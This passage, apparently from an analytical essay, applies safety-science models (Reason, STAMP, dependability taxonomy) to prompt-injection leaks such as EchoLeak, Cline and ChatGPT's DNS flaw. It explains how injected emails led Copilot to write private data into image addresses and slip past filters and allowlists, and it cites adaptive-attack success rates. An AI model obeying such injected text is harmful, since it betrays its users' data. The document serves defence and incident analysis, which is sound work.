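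The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. They could use it to forge tokens, the digital passes that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has signed in. The Board described the group's methods and long history, and nobody doubted that the act was hostile. The Board still concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and attributed the attackers' success to a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

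Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that work. It had not moved its consumer system to automatic replacement, and it had no system to alert staff to aging keys. A separate flaw let a consumer key open business accounts. That flaw arose from customers' request for a single service that listed the keys for both systems.

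The Board's reasoning resembles the second part of the test. If Microsoft had kept replacing keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. Without the flaw that let consumer keys give access to business accounts, the intrusion would have been much narrower. The Board is less convincing about the missing alerts, because someone would still have had to act on an alert to retire the key.

These counterfactuals are more certain than most that an investigator could state about an AI assistant, because a server that no longer accepts a key should reject every token signed with it, while closing one gap around a language model often only lowers the odds of a leak. Still, the inquiry shows that investigators can name both a thief and organisational causes in the same report. *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024), written by a member of the board, calls Microsoft's decisions "a root cause",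 which allows that the attackers were a cause too.

### Guarding against hindsight

After a leak, a feature that everybody liked can look like an obvious mistake. Asking only whether somebody could have decided otherwise doesn't prevent this, because an investigator who knows how the data leaked will find it easy to believe that somebody could have.

The Board relied partly on facts that were available before the intrusion. Attackers had targeted companies' identity systems in 2009 and 2011, although Google found a link between those attacks and Storm-0558 only after the 2023 intrusion became public. After the 2009 attack, Google redesigned its identity system so that it could check tokens against a record of the ones it had issued, and it automated the replacement of keys where possible. Amazon and Oracle had different protections. Microsoft's competitors had thus seen the same danger and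 acted on it, which is much better evidence that it was foreseeable than an investigator's feeling that it was obvious.

The comparison is imperfect because the Board chose the competitors after it knew which company had lost the key. Their protections may have looked better because nobody had recently broken them. The Board also wrote that "any one of the failings described above might be understandable" and condemned Microsoft for the pattern. But a review would probably find a list of failings at any large company if 20 organisations answered questions about it for months.

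For AI assistants, the investigator can look for the same two kinds of evidence: a warning dated before the attack, and a comparable product whose makers had closed the gap. Khan's report of 1 January is a warning about the exact flaw. There was also a warning about Rovo's images, since researchers had already shown the same weakness in several other products. The case against OpenAI's designers is weaker. They had a general warning, because the DNS technique was old, but Check Point Research doesn't compare ChatGPT's sandbox with any other. The open lookups still count as a latent condition, but the investigator has less reason to call the decision to leave them open a poor one.

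### Where tracing should stop

Each decision has earlier causes, and in the Cline case these soon lead outside the project. On 20 November 2025, GitHub changed its rules for temporary build files. It began deleting old files as soon as a project had stored more than 10 gigabytes, instead of once a day. According to Khan, this made it much easier for an attacker to replace a project's files with his own. Nobody at GitHub had any part in building Cline's bot, but the change passes all four parts of the test because it came before the attack, made it easier, was GitHub's to decide, and affects other projects.

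Khan had also written and published a tool that automates this kind of tampering, and he thinks the intruder may have used it. Taken literally, the test might also count his publishing the tool as a latent condition. An investigator who follows every such connection will end up tracing decisions far back through the history of software development.

A latent condition must be traceable to an identifiable party, so "competition in the AI industry" doesn't count, because no one could have decided that there should be less. Within that limit, how far back an inquiry should go depends on who will act on its findings. Cline's managers can't change GitHub's rules, but they could stop the nightly process from using shared files, and they did. An inquiry for Cline can therefore note GitHub's change without investigating it further, though an inquiry for GitHub would start with that change.

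The Board also stopped tracing causes when it reached people with the authority to act. It traced the old key to the halted replacements, the halt to the low priority Microsoft gave to security, and that priority to the chief executive and the directors, whom it asked to publish a plan with dates. It did not examine why customers and investors reward new features. The government had also asked it to review cloud identity systems in general, so it made recommendations to other providers too.

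The Board's finding about culture fits the test less well than its finding about keys. No single person decided on the culture, and nobody can remove it and ask whether the theft would still have happened. The Board inferred it from a pattern of decisions. An investigator who names a culture as a latent condition should list the decisions she infers it from, so that readers can check whether each one made a difference.

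An investigation can also find a latent condition without fully explaining the attack. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key and still didn't know by the end of the review, but the Board could show that the key should have been useless by 2023. An investigator of an AI leak can likewise show that a product had no limit on outgoing requests without knowing why the model complied that day.

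### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

The objection about evidence is largely correct. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. The company soon realised that it had not found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. For six months, anyone who relied on the announcement would have been mistaken about how the theft probably began.

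The Board learned more because it interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation, including written answers and long briefings. But Microsoft declined to explain how it was deciding whether to update its announcement, citing legal privilege, and it lacked the logs that might have shown how the key was stolen. Researchers who report flaws in AI assistants have far less access. They can usually establish conditions in the product by testing it, but all they know about the organisation is when they sent it a report and whether anyone replied.

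This limits what an investigator can find, but the organisational level still belongs in the analysis. She can mark it as unknown and say which records would fill the gap, instead of guessing at a motive from two months of silence. Companies sometimes supply the facts themselves. Cline admitted that it had not acted on Khan's report and that it had deleted the wrong token. No outsider could have proved the token error without help.

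### Known risks that come to seem normal

In an essay that Willison (2025) recommended in December, the security researcher Johann Rehberger proposes that the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" explains why AI vendors leave such conditions in place. An organisation ignores a safety rule or relaxes a standard, nothing bad happens, and the relaxed standard becomes part of its culture. People have used the idea to explain the Challenger disaster. Willison also worried about whether anyone would care without a prominent case in which prompt injection caused real economic harm.

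Rehberger's argument is plausible. Vendors have known about prompt injection since 2022 and have kept adding tools and data sources to their assistants. There was no public evidence of a real theft after EchoLeak and the ChatGPT flaw, so a manager could easily conclude that the risk was tolerable. If he is right, this way of thinking is an organisational latent condition that would help create many of the others.

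The public record of flaws can't confirm normalisation, which requires an earlier standard from which the organisation departed. A vendor that never had a rule against mixing strangers' text with private data has not drifted from one. It may have been ignorant or in a hurry. A company can also accept a known risk after careful thought. Perhaps nobody at Cline read the report in time to come to see the risk as normal. OpenAI's staff found the DNS problem themselves, which slightly weakens the argument for normalisation in the case of that flaw.

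A proper test would need internal records over several years. An investigator could compare a vendor's written conditions for release with the exceptions its managers granted, and check whether exceptions became more frequent after quiet periods. She could also compare the vendor's repair times for injection flaws and for other flaws of similar severity. If managers raised the rate of successful attacks they would accept and cited the lack of known thefts, that would be strong evidence for Rehberger. Delayed launches, or stricter limits after a near miss, would be evidence against him.

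The review of Microsoft contains the closest thing to such records, although it concerns signing keys. In 2002 Bill Gates told the company's staff that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security problems, "we need to choose security". The Board concluded that Microsoft had drifted from that principle. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after an outage in 2021, contrary to its own practice, and no theft came to light for two years, which fits the pattern closely. An investigator would still need to know what managers said to each other in that time to show that they had come to see the old keys as safe rather than forgotten about them.

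## How a deliberate attacker changes the odds

After Microsoft stopped replacing its signing keys, two years passed before anyone discovered a theft. Such a quiet period is useful evidence about the risk of accidents, because storms, worn parts and tired crews are about as common one year as the next. It is weaker evidence about the risk of theft, because an attacker may not have started yet or may still be looking for a way in. Reason's picture of cheese slices with moving holes also suits accidents better than attacks, because in it the gaps in separate defences sometimes line up by chance. A vendor who thinks this way will probably estimate the danger by multiplying small probabilities.

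### One chance in 10,000

Suppose a vendor puts four defences between outside mail and a company's files, and each one misses 10% of the attacks in the vendor's tests. If the defences fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that an attack passes all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. That is excellent protection against a colleague who accidentally pastes an instruction into an email once or twice a year.

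A thief can keep trying. If each message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working and he sends 10,000 different ones, the chance that they all fail is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so he has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The messages have to differ because an ordinary software filter that stops a message once will stop every copy of it. Sending 10,000 strange emails to one company would probably attract attention, but he can test the messages on his own subscription to the same product, where the victim's security staff can't see them.

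An attacker does much better if he can tell which defence stopped him. He can work on one defence until something gets through, then keep what worked and start on the next. If each defence takes ten tries on average, four take about 40, compared with an average of 10,000 if he can see only whether the whole attack succeeded. This assumes that a trick that beats one defence still works when combined with the others. Aim's researchers worked roughly this way on EchoLeak, getting past the link filter before they looked for a way around the list of permitted sites.

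The defences may also fail together. In the extreme case, all four miss the same 10% of messages, so 1 attempt in 10 succeeds and three of the defences add nothing. Even if the four share a blind spot that covers only 1% of attack messages, and otherwise fail independently, about 1 attempt in 100 gets through, a hundred times the rate the vendor calculated. To discover this, the vendor would have to run the same messages through all four defences and count how often they all failed together, because each defence tested separately would still miss 10%.

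The 10% is a share of the messages the vendor chose to test, but an attacker chooses his own. Copilot's link filter missed links written in one standard notation. The filter would have looked nearly perfect on a test set that seldom used that notation, but an attacker who knew about the gap could get past the filter whenever he liked.

### Why similar models miss the same messages

A vendor may use language models for several of its defences: a classifier that screens incoming text, the assistant's own trained resistance, and perhaps another model that checks the answer. These defences are likely to share blind spots, partly because developers train them on similar material. Ravia complains that good collections of real injections are scarce, which implies that many developers rely on the same few. A type of attack missing from those collections will be unfamiliar to every model trained on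 them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors. For three of them, the developers had taken a small language model from the same family and trained it on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks.

Such defences also all try to detect text that attempts to direct an AI. The wording that got Aim's email past Copilot's classifier would help against any defence that looks for text addressed to an AI. Nasr and colleagues report that many of their successful messages were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intention to override the user. A detector could not have flagged them without also stopping more legitimate text. A second detector that checks the same text has the same difficulty.

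Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. Their attacks got past the assistant's model and every detector the researchers evaluated, even when they combined several. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

A defence that does not depend on wording has different holes. Copilot's list of permitted sites would have blocked the outgoing request, however natural the email sounded, if the list had not included the Teams service. That gap was unrelated to the one in the classifier. A vendor can get closer to the independence that the multiplication requires by mixing different kinds of defence. But it has to check their assumptions as well as their technology, because different kinds of defence can still depend on the same false belief, as they apparently did with ChatGPT's sandbox.

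### What persistent attackers achieved

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defences. Ten were meant mainly to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, usually measured with a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr's team instead adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one defence, a model specially trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from the reported 2% to 96%. A detector called PIGuard held up better than most but still let through 71% of attacks.

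The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contestants collectively succeeded in 100%.

The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker in these experiments. They examined each defence mostly by itself, allowed plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, let the automated attacker see the detector's confidence score. They tested whether a defence could be broken and did not try to measure how hard it was. Their results are strong evidence against the near-zero figures, but they don't establish a thief's odds against a complete product.

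More recent figures show what happens between the first attempt and the last. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat takes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, a report that developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for a later model. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks, starting with a known injection and revising it until it worked or the attacker had made 64 attempts.

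The last column of the table shows the success rate calculated by assuming that each attempt independently had the same chance of success as the first.

| Model | Source | First attempt | After repeated attempts | Expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
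| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.66% after 64 | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.23% after 64 | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.59% | 95.41% after 64 | 32% |

Repeated attempts against the four Claude models succeeded less often than the calculation predicts. Some of the test tasks are probably much easier to attack than others, so attackers succeed early on the easy ones and spend most of their later attempts on the hard ones. The 63% figure for 10,000 messages could therefore be too high for a real attacker whose messages keep failing for the same reason.

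GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 resisted the original injections better than Sonnet 5 did, but they failed far more often once the attacker could revise the injections. Five of the seven agents in the *BrowseSafe++* test did clearly worse than repetition alone would predict. One explanation is that the attacker learned from failed attempts. Another is that the original injections were already known, so the developers may have trained their models against similar ones, making the first-attempt rates misleadingly low. In either case, a vendor that chose its model by the first-attempt rate would have picked GPT-5.5 over Sonnet 5 and had less protection against a persistent attacker.

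The attacker's goal mattered too. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 7.90% of the tasks where the attacker wanted it to change something in an application, as Gemini did when it created the calendar event, and in 40.57% of the tasks where the attacker only wanted to alter its answer. An altered answer can be enough to steal data, as in EchoLeak, where the model only had to write an image address into its reply.

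Some of the newest results are much better for defenders. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the system card as reporting that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is impressive, but even if real attacks resemble the tests, the result is statistically consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

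Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, give a reason not to extrapolate from such results. At Google DeepMind, they built an automated attacker that coordinates several AI agents, and tested it in 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in practically every scenario for 150 attempts when the attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the attacker ran on Argon, Argon resisted in only 87 scenarios, and in 66 once the attacker had used all 320 attempts. The defence was the same each time, so a vendor's test result depends on how capable an attacker the vendor can build.

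Argon held out in 66 of 100 scenarios. It would have held out in about 74 if its attacker had been no more productive after the first 150 attempts than before. The difference suggests that the attacker learned as it went, although 100 scenarios are too few to be sure. Feedback also helped the attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios when the attacker could not see the model's reasoning text and in 61% when it could.

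Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences Google places around its models and counted an attack as successful if the model made a harmless but irrelevant tool call. They chose harmless goals to test whether a model obeys the wrong instructions, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous request. Their figures therefore measure one layer of protection, not rates of theft. In a smaller test with the outer defences left on, their attacker succeeded against an older model in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

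Outer defences make attacks less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Safeguards seem to help less against a persistent attacker. After 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they had lowered the success rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The two results come from different models and settings, so the comparison is rough.

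These percentages don't measure a particular company's chance of losing data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, in which indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. A company's chance also depends on how many people attack it, what they want and how long they persist. Google DeepMind (2025) aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex", a realistic goal for layers of defense that a determined attacker may eventually get through.

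### Chance in the drawing and in the theory

The Swiss cheese drawing makes the multiplication that gives 1 in 10,000 seem reasonable. Its slices are separate, and a straight arrow passes through them where the holes happen to align. Several critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, read this as implying that the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly by chance.

Larouzée and Le Coze, who defend Reason, reply that the critics have addressed only the simplified drawing he published for doctors in 2000. In a 1993 drawing, he had included a separate path from managers' decisions directly to the defences. A single decision, such as a cut in maintenance, can then weaken several defences at once, so their failures are no longer independent. Reason added this path after learning from many accident reports, including those on Challenger, that a catastrophe could happen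 without any active error. The path therefore also supports reading EchoLeak as a sequence with no active failure.

Reason's 1990 paper already included the idea of a shared cause, in its distinction between types and tokens of failure. Poor training is a type, and the many separate weaknesses it produces around a plant are its tokens. At Chernobyl, the plan for an electrical test required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and their efforts to continue the test in an unstable reactor led them to disable the remaining defences. Accidents thus have common causes too, since the operators removed several barriers to run one test. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of Chernobyl's safety systems would have wrongly treated the failures as independent, as the vendor with four similar filters did.

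The criticism about independence therefore applies to the drawing of 2000 but mostly not to the theory. The criticism about chance is more serious. Reason wrote in 1990 that chance plays a large part in causing accidents. His assumption that accidents become more likely as latent failures accumulate depends on those failures meeting their triggers by chance. He also thought that an isolated action had a "vanishingly small" probability of getting through all the defences of a well-protected system. These assumptions are reasonable where nobody is arranging the triggers, but a thief writes each email knowing what happened to the last, so his emails are not isolated actions.

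Other critics say the model is too general because it gives users little help in matching slices and holes to real situations. Larouzée and Le Coze regard this openness as one reason for the model's success. They quote Reason's admission that no crucial experiment could refute it, though he never intended it as a scientific model of that sort. For AI assistants, the criticism applies to the theory as well as the picture. Reason explains why several defences might fail together but gives no way to estimate how often they will. In the example of the four filters, how often they failed together made the difference between 1 success in 10,000 attempts and 1 in 10.

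Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers have ignored lessons from earlier disasters. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.) They list Reason's Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, and describe it as a model "in which failure is assumed to be random". This description is too brief to be fair to Reason. He traced most latent failures to decisions by designers and managers, and thought chance partly determined when they would combine, but not whether they existed.

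Kroll and colleagues are more convincing about how organisations use such ideas. They describe managers who multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, sometimes relying on a manufacturer's assurance that each is low, and then ignore the combined risk because it is so small. A vendor does this when it advertises a 1-in-10,000 risk based on four separate tests. They also note that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, as the browser did when it loaded EchoLeak's image from a permitted site.

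However, their approach also starts from accidents. They recommend assuming that the people who operate and manage a system act in good faith and use their best judgement. This assumption is sensible when an investigator interviews a vendor's staff, but it doesn't help her predict what the writer of a malicious email will try next.

### Triggers that someone invents

Reason's claim that people can assess latent failures in advance, but can't foresee every trigger, is more persuasive when there is an attacker, who can adapt to new defences. With accidents, triggers are harder to foresee than latent failures, but they are still partly predictable. A ferry company can't predict every combination of tide, weather and crew, but it can consult tide tables, and fitting better doors doesn't alter the tides or the weather.

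Attackers adapt to better defences, so a list of past attacks quickly goes out of date. In March, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government testing bodies in Britain and the United States, reported on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the contestants consistently found ways past the defences of leading models. By the autumn, developers had learned to stop the triggers they knew about, and attacks carried over from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But Kurakin's team found new attacks that beat Gemini 4 Argon in a third of their scenarios.

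The latent conditions are easier to list than every possible wording of an email, which nobody could have checked. A reviewer could have checked in an afternoon or two whether any site on Copilot's permitted list would fetch an outside address on request. The reviewer would have needed to ask only what each site could do if the model followed the wrong instructions, without guessing who would attack, when, or in what words.

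The results for Opus 4.6 also suggest that conditions around the model strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. VentureBeat reports that one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt in a graphical interface, but never succeeded in 200 attempts against the same model in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards.

Reason's claim still has limits. He said that assessing latent failures depends on "adequate access and system knowledge", which customers and outside researchers often lack. Attackers also find conditions that the designers had not considered part of the system, as Check Point's researchers did with ChatGPT's domain-name lookups. So a vendor's list of weaknesses will be incomplete, even if it is shorter and more stable than a list of possible messages.

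His assumption that risk rises with the number of latent failures also needs adjusting. If stray instructions arrive at random and a product has two open routes for data, closing one might halve the leaks. But if an attacker tries every route, closing one may only delay him until he finds the other. The number of weaknesses matters less than whether any complete path remains from the message an attacker can send to a place he can read.

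## Other methods for analysing the same incident

Reason's scheme has no category for a person who searches for a path through a system's defences, so an investigator has to classify the attacker as a violator or a trigger. Other methods divide incidents up differently. Computer scientists have a vocabulary in which "attack" is a basic term. Safety engineers have a method that leaves the question of who attacked until the end, and researchers have begun to design schemes specifically for AI agents. EchoLeak is a useful case for comparing these methods.

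### Attack, vulnerability and intrusion

Engineers who study dependable computing set up a committee in 1980 to agree on their terms, and added malicious faults to the scheme in a 1992 book. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three linked terms. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is whatever an investigator judges or supposes to have caused the error.

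In this vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault from outside the system, and a vulnerability is a fault inside the system that allows an outside one to do harm. MAFTIA, a European research project, added intrusion as a step between attack and failure. An intrusion occurs when an attack successfully exploits a vulnerability. It leaves the system in a wrong state and may then lead to a failure. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, MAFTIA extended fault tolerance, the ability to keep working correctly despite faults, to malicious faults, so the project treated an intrusion as something a system might survive.

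In EchoLeak, the email was the attack. The vulnerabilities included the gaps in the classifier and the link filter, and the Teams service on the list of permitted sites. The intrusion was complete when the model wrote private data into an image address, and the failure followed when the request for that image carried the data to the attacker's server. If the browser had blocked the request, there would have been an intrusion without a theft. Reason's framework has no separate term for the stage in which the attacker controls the assistant's answer but has received nothing. The term "intrusion" is useful for near misses because it lets an investigator record how far the attack got.

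Avižienis and colleagues also include intruders in the environment in which a system operates, along with users, administrators and natural phenomena. Intruders try to exceed whatever authority they have, and examples include hackers, agents of hostile governments and corrupt insiders. An investigator can therefore put a stranger and a thieving employee in the same category without asking whose rules applied to them, a question that made it difficult to call the email a violation. A colleague who pastes a stray instruction into an email also introduces an external fault, which is nonmalicious but can exploit the same vulnerability. Strictly, neither "attack" nor "sabotage" covers the email from Aim's researchers, because they meant no harm.

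The vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues also makes the model's compliance easier to classify. In Reason's terms, whether it was a technical fault depended on what the vendor had required of the assistant. For Avižienis and colleagues, a system that meets its specification can still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Copilot is not meant to send files to strangers, so the leak was a failure even if Microsoft had specified nothing about instructions in outside mail. Avižienis and colleagues accept that such judgements can be disputable. They also treat the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system, so the model's compliance can be both a failure of the model and a fault in Copilot. They call a fault elusive if nobody can systematically reproduce what activates it, which fits a model that follows an email's instructions on one run and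 ignores them on the next.

By their definition, one system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures, and this trust may be "unthinking or unwilling". Copilot's page trusted the Teams service in this sense, because nothing protected the user if the service passed a request on to an outside address. An investigator can establish this from the product, without knowing what anyone at Microsoft thought about the service.

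Avižienis and colleagues say less about organisations. They observe that deliberate, nonmalicious development faults generally result from trade-offs made for performance, ease of use or economy, and that people often recognise them as faults only after something has gone wrong. The decision to let Copilot read outside mail alongside private files fits that description well. However, they attribute deliberate faults to "bad decisions", so an investigator who follows them has to judge a decision bad before she can record it as a fault. Reason came to hold that the decisions behind latent conditions need not be mistaken.

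"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" also has a category for incompetence, whether of a person or an organisation. Its example is the failed project to replace the American air traffic control system, which wasted $1.5 billion. The paper says a board of inquiry or a court would probably have to decide whether professional malpractice was involved. Its categories don't help an investigator trace a fault back to the release date that contributed to it or the warning that nobody answered. The paper also acknowledges that, for lack of space, it gives confidentiality less attention than the subject deserves, which is a drawback when the incident is a data theft.

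### Starting from what must not happen

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model that explains losses as the result of inadequate control. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, she defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, including losses caused intentionally. A system has goals and constraints on how it may achieve them. Copilot's goal is to answer questions, and one constraint might be that private data must not reach anyone outside the company without an authorised person's consent.

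In STAMP, people and machines enforce constraints by issuing commands and receiving feedback. They do this at several levels. Managers direct a product team, the team determines what the product does, and the product controls what the browser displays. A loss occurs when the commands and feedback fail to keep the system within its constraints.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this model to look for dangers before an accident. Leveson and William Young extended it to security as STPA-Sec. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson treats "hazard" and "vulnerability" as equivalent, defining them as conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst-case environment. For EchoLeak, the loss is the disclosure of private data. The hazard is that the model's input contains both private data and a stranger's text,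 while its answer can cause a request to an outside server. These are Willison's three conditions for theft, worded differently.

The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

- It happens when it should not. In EchoLeak, the model wrote private data into an image address.
- It does not happen when it should. The link filter left an outside address in the answer.
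- It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order. The browser fetched the image before the user could have judged the answer.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long. EchoLeak has no clear example, but in the Reprompt attack Copilot's safeguard covered only the first request.

Each unsafe action points to a missing constraint. The first and third, for example, suggest that the browser should not automatically request an address composed by a model that has read outside text. STPA-Sec differs from the safety version only in the last step, when the analyst includes deliberate acts among the possible causes of each unsafe action.

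The analysis therefore considers the attacker late. Defenders usually know little about who will attack them and have even less control over this, but they can decide which losses are unacceptable and change their own product. The list of losses is also short, so a reviewer can check that every danger on the longer lists traces back to one of them. Brostoff and Sasse made a similar choice when they assumed that the world is dangerous and studied the victim. A constraint on outgoing requests stays useful for longer than a list of known attacks.

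STAMP also suggests an explanation for the unsafe actions. A controller acts on a representation of the thing it controls, and its actions can be dangerous if that representation is wrong. A missile crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy may fire on it, whether a sensor failed or somebody faked the signal. Copilot's list of permitted sites had a comparable defect. It accurately reflected where the browser's request would go first, but not where the Teams service could send it next. Similarly, the model processed a stranger's text as if it were a request from the user. The investigator can record its compliance as an unsafe control action without deciding whether a model can make a mistake or break a rule.

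STAMP puts managers in the same diagram as the browser. Their instructions and release decisions are control actions, while test results and researchers' reports are feedback. The Copilot flaw of February 2024 was feedback about nearly the same hazard as EchoLeak. An investigator using STAMP would ask whether news of that flaw reached the people who decided what Copilot could read, and what they changed in response. These questions about management are more precise than those the dependability vocabulary provides, although the answers are not in the public record.

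The method depends heavily on the diagram. An analyst who did not know that the Teams service could fetch outside addresses would omit that route, much as OpenAI's sandbox left domain-name lookups open. A general constraint on outgoing requests might still cover an unknown route, but only if somebody enforced it at a point every route passes through. Engineers who applied STPA-Sec to systems built around data flows found it limited and extended it, which matters for assistants because their main work is moving information. The evidence that STPA finds more dangers than older techniques comes mainly from safety work. When STPA-Sec's developers first promoted it, they had promising case studies but had not finished a formal comparison with established security techniques.

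### Hopkins's defence of Reason

Leveson's approach is partly a reaction against models that explain accidents as chains of events, in which one failure leads to the next until harm occurs. She counts Reason's model among them. Such models can describe simple systems adequately, but in a system with a lot of software, a loss can occur even when no component has failed, because the requirements were wrong or the parts interacted in a way nobody had planned.

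Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that Leveson has misread Reason. He quotes her claim that Reason "reinvented the domino model", which the safety writer H. W. Heinrich published in the 1930s. Heinrich drew accidents as five dominoes in a row: ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or mechanical hazard, the accident, and the injury. According to Hopkins, even Heinrich admitted that real accidents did not follow this sequence, because a person with faults may never act unsafely and an unsafe act may injure nobody.

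Hopkins lists five criticisms of Reason's model from Leveson's 2011 book: it assumes each failure directly causes the next, assumes a single root cause, emphasises human error, discounts systemic factors, and ignores causes from years earlier. Hopkins can easily answer the last four by pointing to Reason's account of latent conditions.

Hopkins answers the first criticism by distinguishing two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause brings about the outcome as long as nothing else changes, as the first domino does. A necessary cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Hopkins treats each of Reason's barrier failures as necessary but not sufficient. Every accident has an endless number of necessary causes, such as the victim's decision to go to work that day, so Hopkins recommends concentrating on those that somebody can control.

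EchoLeak only partly fits Hopkins's account. Its last steps resembled falling dominoes, because everything after the answer appeared happened automatically. But before that, the classifier might have stopped the email, the search might have passed over it, or the model might have ignored it. Hopkins is also too strict in calling every barrier failure necessary, since the researchers had other routes besides the Teams service.

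Hopkins concedes that the drawing of cheese slices makes the misreading easier, because it doesn't show where the holes came from. He also accepts that barriers often depend on one another, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says this is not a flaw in the model. He wrote the essay for a volume in Reason's honour and acknowledges that Reason shaped his work. Even so, he gives page references for the criticisms he answers, and Reason's texts support him on most of them.

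Leveson's objection is still partly right, because the model an investigator uses affects where they look. An investigator using the Swiss cheese model will list the barriers and ask why each one let the data through. They could miss the path from the Teams service to the attacker's server, because nobody had built a barrier there. They are more likely to notice that gap if they start from the constraint that private data must not leave and ask where nobody enforced it. Hopkins finds nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach and considers it very similar to Reason's. An investigator could reasonably use both.

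### Schemes made for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators examine causes at every level from the organisation down to the individual's unsafe act. They sort the causes of an AI agent's failures into three categories:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and methods, the standing instructions, and the software around the model.
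- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion. They include the task, the tools available, and the information the agent encounters.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest to the harm and result from the other factors.

The third category describes an agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. It includes cases where an agent carries out an undesirable task, even if it does so competently, so Copilot's compliance belongs there. Outsiders lack the evidence to tell which kind of cognitive error it was. It was a failure of understanding if Copilot mistook the email's commands for the user's, and a failure of decision-making if it recognised them as malicious and still obeyed. A record of the model's reasoning might help settle this, but Ezell and colleagues caution that such records do not always reflect how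 a model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues class the attacker's email as a contextual factor, along with excessive access to tools, for which they cite EchoLeak, and the presence of sensitive data in the agent's surroundings. An investigator would therefore group the email with Microsoft's decision to give the assistant so much access, although Microsoft could change only the decision. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between system and context can blur, and advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

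Their lists of factors have no organisational level, even though the methods they borrowed from do. For example, a weak input filter counts as a system factor, but nothing in the lists would prompt an investigator to ask who approved it or what deadline that person faced. The change logs they ask for might show when a filter changed, but not why.

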